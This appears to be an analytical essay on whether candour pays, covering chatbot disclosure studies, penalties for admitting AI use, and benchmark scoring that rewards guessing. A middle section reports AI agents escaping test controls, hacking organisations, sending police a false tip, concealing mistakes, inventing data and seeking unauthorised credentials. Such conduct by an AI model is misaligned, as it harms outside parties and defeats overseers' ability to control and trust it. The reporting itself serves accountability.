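Later field evidence is limited. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a voice chatbot on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. This is far below 80%, but it doesn't show that the penalty has shrunk, because the calls were about work rather than a loan and the study measured responses rather than purchases. The paper's manuscript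 number also suggests that the journal received it in 2022, so the experiment probably predates widespread use of ChatGPT.

Xu and colleagues also made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. This raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and drivers' intention to accept an order by more than 10%, and results still improved when the chatbot identified itself. A platform can therefore recover some of what it loses by being candid, but the added words don't help drivers judge whether the load is a good one.

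The most recent evidence is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which reports a trial of the AI sales agent Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo. The agent's greeting included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites where human sales staff already answered chats, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a serious prospect, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Customers were about equally satisfied, and an AI conversation cost $0.06, compared with $3.40 for a human one.

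A company can tell customers that its sales agent is an AI and still make money from it. Across the sites that took orders or bookings, revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. The same agent might have sold even more without the disclosure, but Tannenbaum did not test this. People also chose whether to open the chat, and those willing to talk to an AI may differ from those who would talk only to a person. The trial had no independent statistical review.

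Website visitors in 2026 may also expect a chat window to be run by an AI, whereas customers in the 2019 experiment were answering the telephone and did not expect one. As with the campaign chatbot's "AI" label, identifying a chatbot probably does a company the least harm when customers have already guessed what it is.

### Admitting to having used AI

A designer or lecturer who uses AI faces a different problem, because customers and students judge the person as well as the work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't.

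Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a report from the researchers' university, gives the size of some of these losses:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed the use of AI.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after such a disclosure.

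Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, meaning how proper people think conduct is for a role. People still expect human effort in writing, thinking and creative work, and using AI can look like a shortcut. Three of the experiments supported this explanation. The loss remained when the researchers controlled for distrust of algorithms, so that distrust can't account for all of it.

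Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law requiring everybody to disclose might not remove the penalty. It also fell whether or not the audience already knew that AI was involved, whereas with the campaign chatbot, confirming what people knew had no effect. Perhaps announcing the use of AI draws attention to a breach of norms that people would otherwise overlook. People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate also penalised its use, though less.

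Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI, for example after running the work through an AI detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article for general readers, Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosure may therefore be the better policy. That depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure lowered trust by 18% and exposure lowered it by 27%, someone who cared only about trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above two thirds.

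Other researchers have found similar penalties. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a clear "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists further examples from news, but reports both positive and negative effects in advertising. The studies it covers all used American, Dutch or British samples, so the penalty may differ elsewhere.

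The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure lowered readers' trust. The study had only 40 participants, so it is weak evidence against 13 experiments with consistent results.

Some of these findings suggest that people penalise the person more than the product. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises a study by Rae in which labelling a text as AI-assisted did not change how much readers trusted its quality, but they considered its author less qualified and thought less effort had gone into it. A customer who only wants a good text then has no reason to leave, but an employer may have a reason not to hire the author, because the text is weaker evidence of what the author can do alone.

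Sales data are harder to interpret. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* describes an analysis of video games on Steam, an online store. After controlling for publisher, developer experience and type of game, the analysis found that games that disclosed AI use had about 53% fewer reviews than games that didn't. Review counts are a rough indication of sales. The gap was larger for more accomplished developers, and there was none among low-quality games. Another factor could explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds that a developer used AI and also reduced reviews by 22%.

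Even without such a factor, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because using AI may have made some of the games worse, and players would have been right to avoid those.

### A market with bad AI systems in it

Researchers can't tell whether buyers respond sensibly to an admission unless they know how good the product really is. Erlei and colleagues knew because they simulated the products. In their experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision alone or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins, worth a few pence, for every right answer.

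Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Every bad system had poor training data, which made it unreliable on new cases. But a third of the bad systems had the same accuracy score as the good ones, about 90%, because a system can do well on a test and badly elsewhere. The rest scored about 65%.

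Three, six or nine of the ten systems in each market were bad. In each market, one group saw only the systems' names, and another also saw their accuracy scores. Each of these six groups had 50 people. A seventh group, of 30 people, saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good systems with certainty. The researchers tested this full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems.

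The next table, calculated from these figures, shows how often somebody who delegated could expect a right answer.

| Bad systems out of ten | Choosing at random | Choosing a high accuracy score | Choosing a system known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 90% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time alone should therefore always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, they should delegate only with the accuracy scores, and when nine are bad, only with full disclosure.

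Showing the accuracy scores didn't significantly change how often people delegated. With and without scores combined, delegation fell from about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad to 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. But showing the scores did make people significantly less likely to choose a bad system, whether three, six or nine were bad.

People with scores also earned more in each set of ten decisions: 36 more coins when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were, or roughly one extra right answer. When nine were bad, they earned only eight more coins, which could easily be due to chance. In that case, three of the four systems with high scores were bad, so even a careful buyer usually chose a bad one.

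In this market, disclosure moved customers from worse products to better ones without reducing overall use. Sellers of bad systems would have lost customers, who were right to switch.

People who saw no scores could learn only by finding out after each decision whether the answer was right. The ten systems changed every time, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates didn't significantly improve. They guessed too close to the middle, like the filmgoers who seem to have expected unreviewed films to be about average.

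Under full disclosure, participants could see which system would be right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated everything. That is around 20% of what they could have earned, or about five right answers out of 30.

Full disclosure raised both use and earnings in the same market of nine bad systems and one good one. People delegated far less often when they could not identify the good system, but even with full disclosure they used it too little.

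Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. They also mention risk aversion, but that is a poor explanation because a 90% chance of 30 coins is safer than a 55% chance, and participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict how often they delegated. Whatever the reason, a developer that proves its system is excellent shouldn't expect every customer who would benefit to use it.

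The group with full disclosure was small. The bad systems were also unusual because they were right on only 15% of yes-or-no questions, so a user could have done well by doing the opposite of what they advised. Prices were fixed, and the researchers made the disclosures for every system at once. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to one candid seller among silent rivals, which is the situation the unraveling argument is about.

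*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a small penalty for disclosing a fault in an experiment on a single AI. The 2,610 participants encountered a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A plain "AI" label had no detectable effect on what they thought of it. A label that named the sycophancy reduced their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Some reluctance was appropriate, because the fault was real. But the labels didn't reduce the AI's influence, so a developer that used one would risk losing a few customers without protecting those who stayed.

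### The drawbacks of a credit card

The strongest evidence that a seller can gain from candour is a field experiment at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. *Improving Customer Compatibility with Tradeoff Transparency* (Buell and Choi, 2025) reports the experiment, which involved 393,036 people who were considering one of the bank's credit cards. One version of the bank's website highlighted each card's best features, while the other also mentioned important drawbacks that companies often leave to the fine print (Roberto, 2020).

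Showing the drawbacks had no significant effect on how many people opened an account, but it changed which cards they chose. Over the following months, new customers who had seen the drawbacks spent 9.9% more than those who hadn't, and their cancellation rate was 20.5% lower. For example, if 10% of the other new customers cancelled, about 8% of those who had seen the drawbacks would have.

Customers who had seen the drawbacks were also less likely to pay late, which, along with the fall in cancellations, suggests that more of them had a card that suited them. Higher spending alone wouldn't show this, because a bank can profit from customers who borrow more than they can afford.

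The gains were larger among people who had owned credit cards before. In this group, those who saw the drawbacks spent 19.2% more a month and were 33.7% less likely to have left after nine months. Experienced cardholders probably knew better which drawbacks would affect them. The benefits were smaller when the bank also offered a financial incentive to choose a particular card, perhaps because people then chose a card for the incentive rather than for how well it fitted their needs.

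These comparisons cover only people who opened an account, and the two versions of the website may have attracted slightly different people. Whether candour attracted better customers or helped the same customers choose better cards makes little difference to the bank, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know if the information improved people's judgement. The bank had also paid Buell to teach its executives.

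An AI developer might not do as well, because the bank was describing trade-offs. A card with a high fee may offer better rewards, which suits some customers, and the others can choose a different card from the same bank. Invented legal citations don't benefit any of a chatbot's customers, and a developer with only one product has no alternative to sell. A developer that offers a fast, cheap model alongside a slower, more accurate and more expensive one is closer to the bank's position. If it said plainly that the cheap model makes more mistakes, some customers could choose the expensive one and the rest could be less likely to be disappointed.

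Information about a drawback can also distract people it doesn't affect. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Too much information?*, research by Soman found that prominent information about borrowing costs helps people who plan to use a credit card as a loan, but may backfire for people who use a card only for convenience. Similarly, a warning that an AI system may invent citations is relevant to a lawyer who needs accurate ones, but not to someone who wants help with a birthday poem.

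### When a lost sale is a good decision

Suppose 100 law firms would buy an AI system if its developer said nothing about its faults. The system summarises contracts well but invents legal citations. Seventy of the firms want it for summaries and 30 for citations. When the developer publishes the weakness, all 30 firms that want citations go elsewhere. So do ten of the others, because they assume that a system with one serious fault must be bad at everything.

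Sales have fallen by 40%. Of the 40 lost customers, 30 were right to leave because the system couldn't do what they needed, and only the other ten made a mistake. The developer may still feel that buyers have punished it for honesty.

The long-term loss from candour may be smaller still. If the 30 firms would have cancelled as soon as they discovered a false citation, the silent developer would end up with 70 customers and the candid one with 60. The candid developer would also have avoided 30 cancellations and the resulting complaints. This loss would be larger if customers rarely discover the fault, or have already paid for several years when they do.

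Companies that track only their sales can't tell customers' good decisions from their mistakes. Erlei and colleagues could because they had fixed each system's accuracy. Participants who avoided a bad system chose well, while those who rejected a system that was right 90% of the time usually chose badly. When customers decline a loan offer after being told they are talking to a chatbot, nobody can tell whether they chose well without knowing their finances.

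Buyers may also reasonably care about things other than accuracy. Someone who gets a call about a loan may want to discuss it with a person, however competent the machine is, and a student may want a professor to read an essay even if an AI would give it the same mark. When a disclosure reveals that they're dealing with an AI, these people have good reason to leave. Leaving is a mistake when a buyer wants only a good result and wrongly assumes that AI must produce a worse one.

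Mistaken losses are most likely when a disclosure surprises people and they can't tell what it implies for them. "This caller is a chatbot" and "I used AI" both leave listeners to guess whether the product is any worse, and many seem to guess that it is. A vague admission of fault has the same problem. For example, people who learned that an AI's confidence scores were wrong also lost trust in its predictions. The ten law firms in the example made the same kind of mistake, and the developer might have kept some of them by publishing the system's accuracy on contract summaries next to its record on citations.

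## What happens to AI companies that report their own failures?

AI developers sometimes have more serious things to disclose than their systems' weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had reached the internet during tests and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. Both companies disclosed further incidents that autumn.

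Police, regulators and journalists reacted badly, but not necessarily to the disclosures. Some objected to the failure itself, and would have done so however they had heard of it. Others objected to how long the company took to tell them. Measuring the penalty for disclosure separately would require knowing what would have happened if the company had said nothing, which nobody can observe directly.

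### OpenAI's six incidents

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's models had concealed mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites, and exchanged messages between training runs that should have been separate.

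OpenAI also set itself deadlines for disclosure. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI may issue an early notice about them, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. The deadlines are therefore tightest for incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would presumably have gone on the slower track.

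The criticism that Fried and Sabin report was about the failures themselves. Many security experts argued that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, and OpenAI partly agreed. The oldest incident was 11 months old, but it is unclear when OpenAI discovered it, so outsiders can't tell how long the company delayed reporting it. No fine, lawsuit or loss of customers appears to have followed from these six incidents in particular.

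But they are a poor test of voluntary disclosure, because OpenAI was under pressure. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It disclosed the six incidents and announced the deadlines 11 days later.

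### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to find out. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on this and other actions its models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

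Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip itself did little damage, since the police had marked it as spam and it apparently diverted no resources.

Anthropic took 81 days to call the police. It took more than two months to notice the tip, so at most 19 days passed between noticing it and calling. Most of the delay therefore came from not looking soon enough, and a faster reporting deadline would have done little to shorten it.

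The police would probably never have complained about a message in their spam folder if Anthropic hadn't explained where it came from, though they didn't object to being told. Disclosing the incident also revealed how long Anthropic had taken to find it, and a company that never looked would have had no such delay to apologise for.

In another case, slow reporting was mostly to blame for the delay. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

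### The European Commission's questions

The most serious consequence so far may come from the European Commission, which can fine AI developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December recounted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

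The breaches are an obvious reason to investigate, whoever reported them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the EU's AI Act covers such failures, because it exempts research.

The companies' disclosures also seem to have raised questions because they were incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. It wanted to know more about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. If this account is right, a fuller disclosure might have satisfied the regulator sooner or given it more to investigate.

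Anthropic's case is the best candidate for a true disclosure penalty. The company found its three breaches by searching its own records. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed. If Anthropic had stayed silent, the Commission might have had little to ask about.

Google offers a rough comparison. Its Gemini AI hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public only after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Bloomberg's report of planned investigations covered OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. This fits the idea that candour attracts regulators, but a single case is weak evidence. The Commission may have learned of Google's breach too late to include it, or may be making inquiries that nobody has reported.

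### Customers and investors

Neither company appears to have published figures on customers or revenue lost after its disclosures, and no outside estimate seems to exist. The only financial evidence comes from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November.

The disclosures did not scare investors away. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the company's value at $965 billion in May, before the disclosures, and about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

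These figures show that a company can publish embarrassing failures and still raise a record sum, though the price might have been higher without the disclosures. Economists usually estimate such effects by comparing the change in a company's share price just after an announcement with the change in the rest of the market. They can't do this for Anthropic's disclosures, because its shares weren't yet trading.

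Investors may also interpret this kind of failure differently from customers. An AI that breaks into a company's computers has shown that it is capable as well as badly controlled, so some investors may have taken the incidents as evidence of a powerful product. If so, the share sale is weak evidence of how they would treat a developer that published a high rate of errors such as invented legal citations, which only make an AI worse at its job.

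### What silence costs

Several companies suffered for not disclosing information. In June, Anthropic faced a backlash over an undisclosed limit on its model Fable 5. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The limit resembles the constraints in the earlier experiments because it affected what customers got from the product.

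OpenAI's delay in disclosing the wiki incident also drew press coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation, and that neither the company nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. But OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI saw the wiki incident as a research finding, unlike the Hugging Face breach, which had harmed a third party.

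These cases fit Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust falls furthest after third-party exposure. They also make hiding an incident look more harmful to a company than it usually is, because people know only about the incidents that companies failed to hide. Suppose ten companies each hide an incident and journalists expose two. Those two may suffer badly, but if the other eight lose nothing, the average loss across all ten is a fifth of the average for the two.

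### How much companies leave out

The best evidence on how often companies don't disclose their AI failures comes from *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms that the media have linked to AI, to 21 companies listed in the United States. The incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed with the US securities regulator in the 12 months after the incident.

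| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal matter, but not the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 cases had even general language that covered both the technology and the type of harm involved. A company might, for example, have warned about self-driving cars but not about injuries, or about privacy but not about chatbots. Much like users who see "ChatGPT can make mistakes", investors who read these filings got a general warning that told them little about what could go wrong.

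The few incidents that did appear in the filings had mostly led to lawsuits, investigations or large losses. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors appeared, nor did any of the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that disclosure became more common over time.

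The result held up in two checks. The researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found no disclosure that their searches had missed. When they left out the five companies with the most incidents, which included Alphabet and Meta, the share without a specific or legal disclosure was still 92.5%.

But this doesn't measure secrecy. Every incident in the database was already public, and companies may have discussed them on their websites or in calls with investors. US companies generally have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so they may not have broken any rules. The database also leaves out failures that the media never covered, which are the ones a company would find easiest to hide.

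Other research also finds that companies talk about risk in general terms more than they report incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks in their US filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, concluded that AI developers and users report too little.

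Developers also vary widely in how much they reveal about their models. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academic researchers, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had added new companies and changed some of the questions, so the fall doesn't mean that each company became more secretive.

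### A promise that a watchdog could check

OpenAI may also have left out something it had promised to publish. In May 2026, it released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy that California's AI safety law requires. The framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

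In September, a nonprofit watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times by not publishing these ratings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that none of OpenAI's major models released since May had them. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, but the Midas Project says that policy doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

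The accusation remains unproven, and the possible fine of up to $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. But the accusation shows how a specific promise can count against a company. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, explained that developers choose their own rules and then have to follow them. If a developer had promised only to "take risks seriously," a watchdog could not have checked whether it kept that promise.

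### Why the company that looks appears worse

A developer that had not looked for breaches could truthfully say that it knew of none. Anthropic found its three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Another search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

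Suppose two companies each carry out 100,000 test runs. Company A's systems misbehave in 20 of them and company B's in 60. Company A reviews every run, while company B reviews a random 5,000. Both recognise and publish every failure in the runs they review.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 20 | 60 |
| Runs reviewed | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures published | 20 | 3 |
| Failures per 10,000 runs reviewed | 2 | 6 |

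Newspapers would report that company A had 20 failures and company B had three. Company A would seem nearly seven times worse, although its systems misbehave a third as often as company B's. Company A's managers might reasonably decide to review fewer runs next year.

The last row corrects the mistake, but readers can calculate it only if both companies say how many runs they reviewed. The correction also works only if the companies choose those runs fairly and are equally good at spotting failures. A company could review 5,000 runs of simple arithmetic and find no failures. Even Anthropic's honest figures are hard to compare with other companies' figures, because a rate per test run depends on how dangerous the tests were.

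The same problem affects any count of incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on whether people had reasons to report them and could do so confidentially or without punishment. A rise in reported AI incidents could therefore mean that systems are becoming more dangerous or that developers are reporting incidents more honestly.

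### Can outsiders rely on what companies report?

Supporters of self-reporting argue that it earns trust and helps everyone learn. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that standardised disclosure would build trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations.

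Some admissions deserve credit because a less honest company would probably not have made them. Anthropic's report of attacks that two victims had not noticed is a fairly good example, although OpenAI's announcement a few days earlier had made such reports easier to publish. OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents is a weaker example, because outsiders had just exposed the wiki episode. No study seems to have measured whether users trusted either company more or less afterwards, or whether any change was justified.

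Critics reply that depending on these reports is dangerous. Fischer and Presta point out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its controls. A company can publish a series of minor incidents, gain a reputation for candour, and leave out the incident that would harm it most. Readers may then assume that whatever is missing from the list has passed a check, the same mistake that Pennycook and colleagues found with unlabelled headlines.

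Both sides can be right about the same report, because it may be good evidence that the listed incidents happened but poor evidence that no others did. They disagree about what share of its failures a company finds and publishes, which outsiders could partly estimate. If independent researchers discovered 20 incidents and the company had already published 15 of them, it would probably have published about three quarters of the incidents that outsiders can find. For incidents that leave no trace outside the company, researchers would need access to its internal records. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but after it had announced the breach itself.

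## What would make honesty pay for AI developers?

Suppose a developer discovers a fault in its AI system. Telling customers will certainly cost it *d* in lost sales and standing. Hiding the fault costs nothing unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *p* and costs *e*. If the developer cares only about these costs, candour pays when

*d* < *p* × *e*

With *d* = 10 and *e* = 25, exposure has to be likelier than 40%.

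Exposure tells customers about both the fault and the concealment, so *e* normally includes the 10 that the developer would have lost by disclosing the fault. The other 15 is the penalty for hiding it. If customers didn't mind the concealment, *e* would be only 10, and the developer would do better to stay silent unless exposure was certain. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest after third-party exposure, which suggests that people do mind the concealment.

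The condition doesn't account for repeated dealings. Developers sell new models to the same customers, who may stop believing a company that is caught hiding a fault. That raises *e*. A record of accurate admissions could also lower *d*, because customers would have more reason to believe the company's good news.

It also treats *d* as fixed, but *d* depends on competitors. A customer put off by a published error rate can go to a rival that publishes no error rate and may make more errors. If every rival published its rate, fewer customers would have a reason to leave.

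The most serious omission is harm to users. If exposure has a 20% chance, silence costs the developer 5 on average and disclosure costs it 10, so it stays silent and saves 5. Users may lose 30 by relying on answers they would have checked after a disclosure, but the developer doesn't count that loss unless a court, a regulator or departing customers make it bear the loss.

### How tests reward guessing

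Developers face a smaller version of this choice when they train a model either to guess or to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever information the model has about the answer. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so they tend to select models that guess.

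The remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c*, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) points from answering. That is more than 0 only if

*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

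OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the summary's figures.

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
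| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, it scores much lower than the other model, and both would have done better by refusing every question. However, the questions included no warning that wrong answers would lose points.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some school exams do. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that the more cautious model, GPT-5-mini, was at no disadvantage when told the scoring rules. Told to make its best guess, it answered almost every question and slightly beat o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

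They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they conflicted. On the ordinary test, this reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. A developer that wanted the highest accuracy would have rejected the method. When the test stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method raised every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

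The method also seemed to help slightly when the stated penalty was zero. But the researchers had changed it for that case, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that a single technique performs better under both rules.

Stating the penalty was not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the extra check, so they were still guessing far too often. Developers can train a model to answer only above a stated level of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for doing this and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

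### Who has changed the scoring?

Most of the tests that developers compete on have not changed. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could score that answer below one containing factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some developers also use GSM8K for training, where the model gets no reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem.

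The clearest exception is a 6,000-question benchmark launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It deducts one point for each wrong answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for the penalty.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score after penalties. The other figures in this table were calculated from the published ones and rounded.

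| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Incomplete or no answer | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

A lawyer who checks every answer anyway might prefer Claude, which gets more questions right. Someone who can't check should probably prefer Gemini.

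Buyers are more likely to see a company's overall ranking than its result on one benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives this benchmark 15% of the weight in its main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers. With those weights, Gemini would earn about 10.3 points out of 15 and Claude about 8.4, so caution raises a model's score in that part of the index. But most of the other tests score tasks as passed or failed, so admitting to being stuck scores no better than submitting bad work. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test that gives zero to any document containing a serious fabrication, but the index doesn't include it.

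Google's models have become much more cautious. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of the benchmark, meaning that when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the new version is 11%. The questions have changed and Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious, so the fall is only suggestive evidence that the scoring worked.

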